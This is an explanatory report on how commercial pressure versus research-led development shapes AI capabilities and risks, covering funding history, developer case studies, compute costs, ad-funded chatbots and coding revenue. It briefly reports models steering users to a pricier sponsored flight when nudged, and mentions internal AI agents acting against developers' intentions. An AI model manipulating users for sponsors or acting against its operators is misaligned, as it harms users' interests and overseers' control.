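# How the pursuit of profit shapes AI capabilities and their risks, compared with development led by research labs

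## Who builds advanced AI, who pays for it, and what "commercial" and "lab-led" mean

Most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now takes the form of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from very large quantities of text and gain capabilities such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. A few organisations, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They all employ scientists with long-term research aims, but they are also businesses, or parts of businesses, that need to keep customers and satisfy shareholders.

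People disagree about which side of that arrangement is more dangerous. Some think the danger comes from selling, because a company that needs revenue will build what sells, release it early and take too little care. Others think it comes from the research, because a laboratory with no customers could still build something it cannot control.

AI is unusual in that private firms lead its development while researchers are still finding out what it can do and what can go wrong with it. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares this with nuclear energy. Academics supplied the first ideas for nuclear energy, the US government ran the Manhattan Project, and private firms came in only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. CNAS concludes that market forces will probably influence both which AI capabilities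 companies develop and where those capabilities spread. The paper takes this as its starting assumption and does not try to measure the effect.

### How developers train, test and release a model

The Swiss public model Apertus is a convenient example, because its makers published their data, code and intermediate versions, which commercial developers rarely do.

Developers first collect text, mostly from the web, then filter it and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program checks which token came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. (Mathematically, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to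 the correct token.) *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a run over 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, on up to 4,096 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. The larger of its two models has 70 billion parameters. The developers left out web pages whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away, even if an earlier crawl had copied the page before the owner objected.

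A pretrained model can continue a text, but it needs post-training to become a good assistant. The developer first trains it on many examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The developer then trains it on preferences. People or other models judge which answers are better, and those judgements become a reward signal, a score that the model learns to raise. Developers also take reward signals from tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass its tests. The choice of reward signal largely determines how the model will behave, and a company may have commercial reasons for preferring one signal to another.

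Next the developer tests the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured their models' knowledge and ability to follow instructions in dozens of languages, ran safety benchmarks, and checked whether the models could recite passages from their training data. The models mostly could not, even when a passage had appeared 128 times in training. The researchers still warned that the models may produce false or toxic text, and advised further testing before anyone relied on them.

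Deployment means making the model available for use. Very often the developer's own staff and systems use it first, which is called internal deployment. Outside users may then get access through an app, through a programming interface that lets other companies build on the model, or by downloading the parameters and running it themselves. Release can come in stages. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" only, because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The public launch followed on July 9, according to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

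Computing power makes all this expensive, and a rule of thumb gives an idea of how expensive. Pretraining takes about

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For the larger Apertus model that comes to 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (round numbers, for illustration only). The run then needs about 4.4 million chip-hours, which is some 45 days on 4,096 chips, and costs around $9 million. A national research programme can afford that.

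But the computation needed grows with the product of *N* and *D*, so a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times the computation. At the same prices, that would cost nearly $900 million. This covers one successful run, but not failed experiments, post-training, salaries or the cost of answering users afterwards. Very few universities or donors could pay that much, as many AI researchers have found when trying to fund their work.

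### How the money changed

Advertising revenue paid for much of the ambitious AI research of the 2010s. Google started Google Brain in 2011, and Facebook opened a research laboratory in 2013. Both companies made large profits from advertising and could let scientists follow their interests. They used some of the results to improve search, translation and the ranking of posts.

Wealthy individuals paid for much of the rest. DeepMind began in London in 2010 with money from a few technology investors. Some of them cared less about any product than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges from backers including Elon Musk.

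Patronage did not provide enough money, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm that could take investment. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. OpenAI still had little to sell until after November 30, 2022, when it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that it presented as a research preview. Within months ChatGPT had become a consumer platform, a product that very large numbers of people use directly, and OpenAI was charging for a better version.

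By 2026 frontier developers were raising money from monthly subscriptions, usage fees from businesses, advertising (OpenAI now places ads in ChatGPT) and the sale of shares. *The real reason not to IPO* (Albergotti, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having once been essentially research laboratories, without revenue models or Wall Street analysts. This fits the OpenAI of 2016 well but Anthropic less well, since former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with money from investors who presumably hoped for a return from the start.

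### What the two terms mean

AI development is commercial when the main influence on its direction and pace is expected revenue from products, and lab-led when the main influence is a research agenda, regardless of who funds the work.

One way to tell them apart is to ask what an organisation would do if the revenue expected from a capability suddenly fell to nothing. The work is commercial if the organisation would abandon it or slow it sharply, and lab-led if the organisation would continue at much the same pace for as long as the money lasted. The word "main" leaves room for mixtures, and the terms fit individual projects better than whole organisations, because one company can run both a chatbot business and a programme in pure mathematics. The test is hard to apply because nobody outside a company can observe what it would have done without the prospect of revenue, and its executives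 may not know either.

Arguments about profit and AI often conflate the motives of the people in charge, the source of the money, and the place where harm first occurs.

Motive means what founders and executives want, such as wealth, scientific discovery, fame, or a dangerous technology controlled by people they trust, usually themselves. Sincere motives alone do not determine what an organisation does. For example, a founder who does not care about money may still have to raise a lot of it.

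AI developers can get money from customers, advertisers, investors, donors, a parent company or the state, each with its own expectations. Investors eventually want a return, but they may wait a long time for it, and in the meantime a company may not need customers.

Harm can begin in a product, as when a chatbot gives a distressed teenager bad advice. It can also begin inside the developer's own organisation before anything is sold, as when a thief copies the model's parameters or an AI agent working on internal systems does something its operators did not intend. Some harm falls between the two. If a company uses AI internally to target advertisements better, it has not sold the model, but the effects reach everyone who sees the advertisements.

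AI organisations differ in their motives (greedy or pure), their funding (investors or patrons) and the risks they pose (harmful products or laboratory accidents). Nearly every combination of the three exists, so investor funding does not necessarily come with greedy motives or harmful products.

### Five hard cases

DeepMind's work has become more commercial under the same owner and with mostly the same source of money. After Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind spent years on projects with no obvious customer. Its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to earn two of its scientists a share of a Nobel Prize. The company lost money for most of that period, and Google's advertising business covered the losses. By the test above, this was lab-led development inside a highly commercial company. In April 2023,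 five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. The new unit's largest task became Gemini, the model that now runs in Google's search engine and office software. Google DeepMind still does basic science, but competition for users has shifted the balance toward commercial work.

Safe Superintelligence is nearly the opposite case, with investors' money but no product yet. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, after a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) attributes that clash to ideology, saying Sutskever held to the nonprofit ideal while Altman favoured a profit-making company. OpenAI's board gave a different reason at the time, that Altman had not been candid with it.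 Safe Superintelligence promises a single product, a safe superintelligence, and a business model under which its work is "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The same statement commits the company to advancing capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so its insulation from commercial pressure is not a promise to go slowly.

Safe Superintelligence has kept to its plan not to sell products. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that the company had released no model, product or paper by November 25, 2026. The forecasting firm counts about $8 billion in funding: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia in July 2026. That is enough to support a staff of roughly 50 for a very long time. Nvidia invested after a rare look at the company's research, and the deal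 will give Safe Superintelligence about ten times its previous computing power, according to NVIDIA (2026). Globes expects much of the money to return to Nvidia as payment for chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company and one of the largest sellers of AI products, is also an investor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

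This is lab-led development for now, but it is less clear whether it can stay that way. The last known valuation, $32 billion, makes sense only if investors expect enormous revenue one day. In August 2026 Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and one of them, Gavin Baker, announced that a model was days away. No model appeared, which is mild evidence that the company is insulated from such pressure, or that the rumour was wrong. Sutskever has also relaxed his own position a little, saying in late 2025 that even a "straight shot" at superintelligence could involve gradual release (FutureSearch, 2026).

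DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that surprised the industry in early 2025 with a cheap and capable model, used to be the standard example of a laboratory with a patron. Until 2026 all its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also founded (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In June 2026 the company raised about 50 billion yuan (some $7 billion) in its first outside round. Liang put in around 20 billion yuan himself, enough to keep control. He told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent, according to an unnamed source cited in Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. He may have meant it, or he may have thought investors would like to hear it.

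A second funding round followed within months. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports from company registration records that the new investors together hold 17.3%, at a valuation of about 615 billion yuan ($92 billion), 50% higher than in June. They include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL, two state-owned telephone companies, a car maker and a household appliance maker. Yicai Global adds that attention has turned to how DeepSeek will produce commercial results to match. Liang's motive may not have changed in these months, but the expectations around him certainly have, and his control of the company is what allows him to resist them.

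Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is also hard to classify, because it can profit from a model without selling it. Nearly all its income comes from advertising, and for several years it let anyone download its Llama models for free. A better model can still raise Meta's income by choosing posts and advertisements more precisely. CNAS counts such internal use as a separate market, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. This work is commercial even if Meta gives the model away, because expected revenue guides it. Yet Meta also has a unit named Superintelligence Labs, and in 2025 it reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence. After being refused, it hired Gross, then the smaller company's chief executive. Advertising could be paying for a lab-led programme at Meta, as it once did at DeepMind. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the unit's work expected revenue would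 justify.

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), without investors or a profit motive. Anyone may use it, including commercially. EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, describes the project as "not a conventional case of technology transfer from research to product". CSCS (2026) reports in its announcement of version 1.5 that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and that a news outlet in Basel uses it to search parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their minds. Apertus is therefore both lab-led and deployed, and a wrong translation in Ticino can do harm whether or not anyone profits from the model.

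Apertus shows that a public body can carry out every step from raw text to released model without seeking revenue, at a scale well below the frontier. It does not prove that advanced AI can do without the market. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Nobody has yet tried the same thing publicly at a hundred times the cost, and whether a public body could do it depends on budgets and political will.

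### Two thought experiments

Suppose a charity ran a chatbot with a billion users, had no shareholders, showed no advertisements and sold nothing. A tiny version of this already exists. Public AI offers Apertus 1.5 to the public through a chat page that requires no login (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

Some dangers would shrink because the charity would gain no income from keeping people talking longer. Donors also like to see usage rise, however, so some of that pressure could remain. Other dangers would remain because they come from scale. If each of a billion users asked one question a day, and one answer in a million did serious harm, there would be a thousand harmful answers every day. The charity might also train its model on users' ratings, because ratings are plentiful and staff want people to like the service, and end up with a model that flatters users.

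Running a model for users also costs money. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model the size of the larger Apertus produced a thousand tokens a day for each of a billion users, it would use as much computation every 45 days as the original pretraining run did. On the earlier assumptions, that would cost about $70 million a year, which a large charity could afford. A model ten times the size that produced ten times as much for each user would cost $7 billion a year. Actual costs would be higher, because real services use their chips less efficiently than training runs do. To cover costs on that scale, a charity would need a government, a very rich patron or paying customers. OpenAI faced much the same choice in 2019.

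Suppose a firm seeks only profit but has nothing on sale yet. It trains a powerful model, keeps it in-house, and uses it to speed up its own research, hoping to build a far more valuable product later. It has no customers to complain, no reviewers, and no injured users to sue it. Any early harm would arise inside the firm, and outsiders might never hear of it. CNAS says that internal use in general can hinder transparency and create risks of misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) that governments find hard to manage.

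The development is commercial by definition, since expected revenue drives it. Yet from the outside the firm looks like Safe Superintelligence, which also has investors and chips, works in secret and has no product. An inspector could learn what each firm was building and how well it guarded the work, but would struggle to establish the firm's motive. A rule that depended on motive would therefore be very hard to enforce, and a rule that applied only to products would miss both firms.

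### Profit, ambition or rivalry

There are three main views of what drives the risk from AI. Some people blame profit, because a firm gains from moving quickly while much of the harm from an accident falls on others, so it takes more risk than society would choose. Others blame the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. People who believe that AGI will transform the world, and that they are the right ones to build it, may hurry even without pressure from customers, and Liang's reported words to his investors at least fit that description. A third group blames rivalry between states. CNAS warns that the American wish to stay ahead of other powers could produce a race in which worries about misuse and misalignment lose priority, but adds that an American pause could hand the advantage to rivals who do not pause. Supporters of this third view cite the Soviet Union, which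 had no shareholders and still built nuclear and biological weapons, with a deadly leak of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Those who blame profit reply that nearly all the leading AI developers are companies, and that a government has to weigh public support and stability against speed in a way that a firm does not. The three causes also reinforce one another, since ambition needs money and governments rely on private firms. Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if the prospect of revenue disappeared. Those who blame profit expect that the race would slow a great deal, while the other two groups expect that patrons or defence ministries would pay for it instead.

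## Which capabilities customers and advertisers pay for

Revenue can affect which capabilities companies develop and how fast. Economists studied this question long before chatbots existed, mainly in factories and medicine, and their results give some idea of what to expect from AI companies.

### How markets steer invention

The standard theory comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*. Suppose inventors can design machines for either of two groups of workers, one with *H* members and the other with *L*. In Acemoglu's model, the profit from a new machine for the first group, relative to one for the second, is

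*V_H* / *V_L* = (*p_H* / *p_L*)^(1/*β*) × (*H* / *L*)

where *p_H* and *p_L* are the prices of the goods that each group makes, and *β* is a constant between 0 and 1. The part with prices is the price effect: inventors gain more by helping to make expensive goods. The part with *H* and *L* is the market-size effect: a machine that more people can use will sell more copies.

These effects work in opposite directions. If the first group grows, more people can use its machines, but the group also makes more goods, so the price of those goods falls. The outcome depends on *σ*, which measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. After prices adjust, and with existing technology held fixed, the profit ratio is proportional to (*H*/*L*)^((*σ*−1)/*σ*), so a growing market attracts more invention only when *σ* is above 1. For example, if *H* doubles relative to *L*, inventing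 for the first group becomes about 41% more profitable in relative terms when *σ* is 2, but half as profitable when *σ* is 0.5.

Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, tested the market-size effect on medicines sold in the United States. Sales figures alone cannot show whether demand leads to more research, because a good new drug also increases sales. They therefore used the ageing of the population, which drug companies do not control. As the baby boomers grew older, the market shrank for drugs taken mostly by young people and grew for drugs taken by the middle-aged. A 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to 4–6% more new drugs of that type. Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used sales in several countries and also found a positive effect, but it was roughly twenty times weaker, at about 0.23%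 for each 1%.

The market for AI help with software is far larger than the market for AI help with mathematics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 1.9 million software developers and testers, with median pay of around $130,000, so employers spend roughly $250 billion a year on their pay. Fewer than 3,000 Americans hold the title of mathematician (the Bureau counts professors separately), and their pay totals perhaps $300 million a year. If AI companies followed payrolls alone, they would put hundreds of times as much effort into software as into mathematics.

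The comparison with drugs is loose, though, because training a language model on one kind of task often improves it at others, whereas a new heart drug does nothing for asthma. What a company can sell should therefore have less influence on what its models can do.

### The share of the value that a company can keep

To make a profit, an inventor also has to keep some of an invention's value, and most keep very little. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the benefit from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. A company therefore has good reason to look for the unusual inventions whose value it can keep.

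Suppose a company can build either a coding agent for insurers or a system that detects disease outbreaks early from hospital records. Each would be worth $10 billion to society and cost $500 million to develop. Insurers can see how much the agent saves them, and they lose those savings if they stop paying, so the company captures 20% of the value, or $2 billion. Outbreak warnings mostly benefit people who avoid getting sick and never learn that the warnings protected them, so the company captures only 1% of the value, or $100 million, from a few health ministries.

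A profit-seeking company would make $1.5 billion on the coding agent and lose $400 million on the outbreak system, although society would gain $9.5 billion from either one. If the company could collect only 1% of the outbreak system's value as revenue, the system would have to be worth more than $50 billion before the company would build it.

Delay also reduces what a company can earn. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that companies run fewer drug trials for cancers that patients survive for longer. Those trials take more years, which leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. AI developers have even less time. CNAS expects a more capable rival and a free model of about the same quality to appear within a few months of a leading model's release. This should favour capabilities that customers will pay for immediately.

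### What each way of charging rewards

AI companies charge in several ways, and each gives them different reasons to improve a model. Suppose a person uses 2 million tokens a month, and producing the answers costs the company $1 per million tokens. The company could earn $8 a month from this person's use through a flat subscription, a fee of $4 per million tokens, or 100 advertisements at 8 cents each. The table shows what happens if the person's use doubles and the number of advertisements doubles with it.

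| Way of charging | Monthly profit at 2 million tokens | Monthly profit at 4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $6 | $4 |
| Usage fee | $6 | $12 |
| Advertising | $6 | $12 |

A company that sells subscriptions needs people to stay subscribed, but every extra question they ask costs it money. It gains from being very useful occasionally and from answering cheaply, so it has reason to limit heavy users and to send easy questions to a smaller model.

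Usage fees reward work that customers value enough to keep buying, such as long programming jobs. They can also reward wordiness, because a model that uses 50,000 tokens on a job brings in more revenue than one that uses 20,000. Customers who compare bills limit this. Some sellers charge for results instead. The customer-service company Intercom, for example, charges 99 cents for each query that its AI agent resolves. Intercom therefore benefits from using fewer tokens, but also from defining "resolves" loosely.

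Advertising income also rises with use, but users do not pay for the extra use, so they have less reason to stop when the answers are no longer very useful. Advertisers pay for attention and, above all, for signs that somebody is about to buy something, so a question about running shoes is worth far more to them than one about Kant. A company funded by advertising therefore has reason to become very good at shopping advice. It also has reason to keep people talking, which may be easier if it trains its models on users' approval.

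### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026 and began testing ads in February with adults in the United States who used ChatGPT for free or on the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence answers, that advertisers will not see conversations, and that the company does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". During the test, OpenAI would not show ads near health or political topics, or to anyone it believed to be under 18.

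ChatGPT's advertising business reached an annualised run rate (recent revenue scaled up to twelve months) of $100 million in under two months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By August 31 the rate had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief later put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. The last figure may reflect a seasonal peak, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. By October 21 more than 100,000 had run a campaign at some point, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

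OpenAI has promised its investors much more advertising revenue. Axios reports targets of $2.5 billion for 2026, $11 billion for 2027, $25 billion for 2028, $53 billion for 2029 and $100 billion for 2030. A straight line through the reported run rates gives less than $1 billion of actual revenue for 2026, so OpenAI will probably miss its first target by a wide margin. The 2030 target assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 a year from each. With the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in October, even the Cyber Monday rate is only $2.50 a year from each. To reach $36, OpenAI would have to show each user many more ads, charge advertisers much more for them, or both.

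#### How OpenAI separates ads from answers

One set of programs writes ChatGPT's answer and another chooses the ad. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, which it uses to find possible ads. A language model suggests more. Filters then remove ads that are irrelevant or break the rules, and an auction decides which ad appears below the answer and what the advertiser pays.

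*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes it as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a hot-sauce maker bids $2 with a relevance of 0.5, and a supermarket bids $3 with a relevance of 0.3. The scores are 1.0 and 0.9, so the hot-sauce maker wins despite its lower bid and pays $1.80.

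According to OpenAI's Asad Awan, quoted by Search Engine Land, the model that writes answers receives no information about whether an ad is present and can discuss one only if the user asks. If OpenAI keeps to this design, advertisers have no direct way to change an answer.

Advertisers can still influence what OpenAI builds. OpenAI says that most campaigns now use bids based on clicks or outcomes such as a sale, so the company earns more when conversations lead to purchases. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the business (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). OpenAI developed this capability because advertisers would pay for it.

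OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in a March update that ads had made no difference to the company's own measures of consumer trust in the first weeks of a small pilot. In an outside audit, Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts to represent users of different incomes and races, and collected 3,602 ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income associated with an account. If that effect compounds, an account associated with $50,000 more income had just over a third of the odds. Such an audit cannot show whether OpenAI's system or the advertisers' choices caused the difference.

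#### What could happen without the separation

Models will promote a sponsor's product if a company tells them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models toward a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. Users can prevent this with a short request for a table, which stopped sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

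*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a shop where an AI agent buys on people's behalf and tends to choose products near the top of the list. Six sellers could embellish their descriptions and bid for a better position, and the shop chose how much those bids counted in the ranking. Over 20,000 rounds, the shop and the sellers learned by trial and error what made them money, and consumers' gains (quality minus price) ended up 37% lower than in an honest market. When the shop ranked by quality and only the sellers learned, consumers did about 10% better than in the honest market, because the best sellers could afford the most promotion. In a further test, the sellers' tactics became harmful only when bids alone decided the ranking.

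The shopper in Affonso's simulation is a formula with biases taken from studies of real models, so the 37% is not a forecast. OpenAI's system also differs from the simulated shop, since it takes relevance into account and sells a space below the answer instead of a place in it. The simulation is more useful as a warning about agents that buy things themselves, because their users may never see the options the agents passed over.

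#### Who gains from ads

Advertising can also pay for service to people who would otherwise get none. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a single company that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. Customers differ in how much they value quality. If the company improves its cheap plan, some customers will switch to it from the expensive one, and the company counts that loss as a cost of serving people who would pay little.

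If customers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each unit of quality for a customer at *θ* is worth *θ* − (1 − *θ*), or 2*θ* − 1, to the company before the cost of computing. This is negative for everyone below 0.5, so a company that sells only subscriptions gives them nothing useful. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each unit of quality also brings in 0.2 from advertisers, but the ads halve its value to the user. The company's gain per unit becomes ½(2*θ* − 1) + 0.2, which is positive for everyone above 0.3, so customers between 0.3 and 0.5 now get a service.

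Other customers lose out in the full model. Plans with some advertising become worse than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions, which makes them a poorer alternative to the ad-free plan. The company can then charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers overall than either a ban or no limit. But they model a company with no competitors, whereas a dissatisfied ChatGPT user can switch to Gemini or Claude. They also assume, without testing this, that better answers make advertising more valuable.

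Anthropic has decided not to sell advertising and publicized the decision in a Super Bowl commercial. Its promise also rules out sponsored links beside conversations and product placements that users did not ask for, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has fewer free users to support. The decision suits both Anthropic's stated principles and its commercial position, so it is poor evidence of which matters more to the company.

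### Coding and office work

Industry insiders generally expect businesses to pay more for AI than consumers or governments will, according to CNAS. OpenAI, which relies more on consumers than Anthropic does, expects businesses to provide around 40% of its revenue by 2030. Businesses now mostly buy help with software and with back-office work such as IT support. Governments buy similar tools, but many outside the United States also want models that they control and that suit local needs. That gives developers a reason to build some capabilities, such as skill in a national language, that demand from private customers might not support.

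Coding has become the clearest commercial success. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns shares in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that businesses spent $4 billion on AI coding tools in 2025, 55% of their spending on AI tools for particular departments. In February 2026 Anthropic said its programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, out of $14 billion for the whole company. Coding's total share of Anthropic's revenue was higher, because other companies also pay to use its models in their programming tools.

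These figures do not prove that customers steered the research. Models might have become good at coding first because the internet contains an enormous amount of code and computers can automatically check whether a program passes its tests. Customers might then have bought what was available.

Spending on training is better evidence, because companies decide on it before they have anything to sell. Developers now build training environments that imitate workplace software, such as a spreadsheet or a sales database, where a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025), citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments within a year. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers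 $150 an hour to help train its models to do junior bankers' work. A company is unlikely to choose that work out of scientific curiosity.

Companies also drop unprofitable capabilities. OpenAI's video app Sora was popular at first, but CNAS reports that it failed because the computing cost more than the app could earn. But demand does not explain every decision. CNAS expects that erotica could be very lucrative, yet OpenAI put its planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT on hold indefinitely in March 2026. Companies also often misjudge demand, and they cannot direct research toward a market they have not noticed. The success of both ChatGPT and Claude Code apparently surprised their makers.

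#### What companies may be neglecting

Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. The cost of computing could explain this share even if companies and universities had the same interests.

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020) looked more directly at the choice of subjects in *A narrowing of AI research?* They used software to sort a large collection of AI papers by topic and compared those from companies with those from universities. They found that the range of topics across the field had recently stopped widening. Company research covered a narrower range than academic research and had more influence on other researchers. It concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and focused less on health applications and the social effects of AI.

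This fits the theory of capture, since companies do the least research where its value would be hardest to collect. But companies have more chips and data than universities, so they would probably favour these methods even without a profit motive. The study also predates ChatGPT, and companies have since become more secretive, so their published papers now give a less complete picture of their research.

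### Replacing workers or helping them

Businesses buy AI partly to save on wages. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that this leads companies to invest too much in replacing workers and too little in creating new tasks for them. The argument depends on a gap between what a worker costs an employer and what the worker could produce elsewhere.

Suppose a worker costs an employer $30 an hour, including taxes, and could produce $22 an hour in the next best job. A machine can do the same work for $27 an hour. The employer saves $3 an hour by buying the machine, but society loses $5 an hour because the machine uses $27 of resources to free up labour worth $22.

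Taxes contribute to the gap. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at 25.5–33.5% but software and equipment at only about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. The gap is also wider where employers pay more than the going rate, or where workers who lose their jobs would struggle to find new ones.

Critics reply that new kinds of work have appeared before without anyone planning them. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that the creation of new tasks has slowed since the 1980s while automation has sped up.

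Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2023) make a different objection in *The Turing Transformation*, that automating one person's skill can create opportunities for others. Satellite navigation made a London taxi driver's memory of the streets less valuable, but it allowed many more people to drive for a living. By this reasoning, a developer cannot know in advance whether a capability will replace workers or help them.

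There is also a profitable market for tools that help workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who received an AI assistant. With it, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. But business customers seem to favor handing whole tasks to AI. In its September 2025 *Economic Index*, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat app. These figures show that companies pay for automation, but not that they pay for too much of it, because delegating a task doesn't necessarily eliminate a job.

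### AlphaFold and the mathematical proofs

Companies have put a lot of effort into biology and pure mathematics, which is odd if they build what they can sell. DeepMind gave away more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, but AlphaFold began as lab-led work funded by Google's advertising profits.

Commercial interests became more visible later. Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to discover drugs with this kind of technology. In January 2024, Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million upfront and potentially nearly $3 billion more. Google DeepMind became more restrictive once it could see how to profit from the technology, and it did not allow commercial use of AlphaFold 3 when it introduced the model that year.

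Mathematics is the harder case, because the main results came in 2026 from companies with paying customers and investors to satisfy. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The problem carries a $1 million prize. According to a September 2026 report in Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours in total. If each agent cost more than about $1.14 an hour, the computing cost more than the prize. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist, wrote in October that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof behind new, slightly faster methods for two classic computing problems.

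General training explains part of this. Computers can check the answers to many mathematical problems, which makes these problems convenient for teaching a model to reason, and the skill carries over to programming and other work. A company that trains models this way also makes them good at mathematics. But this does not explain why OpenAI then used 880,000 agent-hours on one famous problem.

Prestige could explain that. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and they compete for researchers who admire this sort of achievement. At $5 an hour for each agent, the Navier–Stokes run would have cost $4.4 million, compared with about $8 million for a thirty-second Super Bowl commercial that year.

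The companies may also see mathematics as practice for automating their own research. They want large teams of agents to work on hard AI problems for days at a time, and mathematics is a good place to develop the method because a proof checker can confirm whether the agents have succeeded. If this is their motive, they expect the revenue to come later, from better models.

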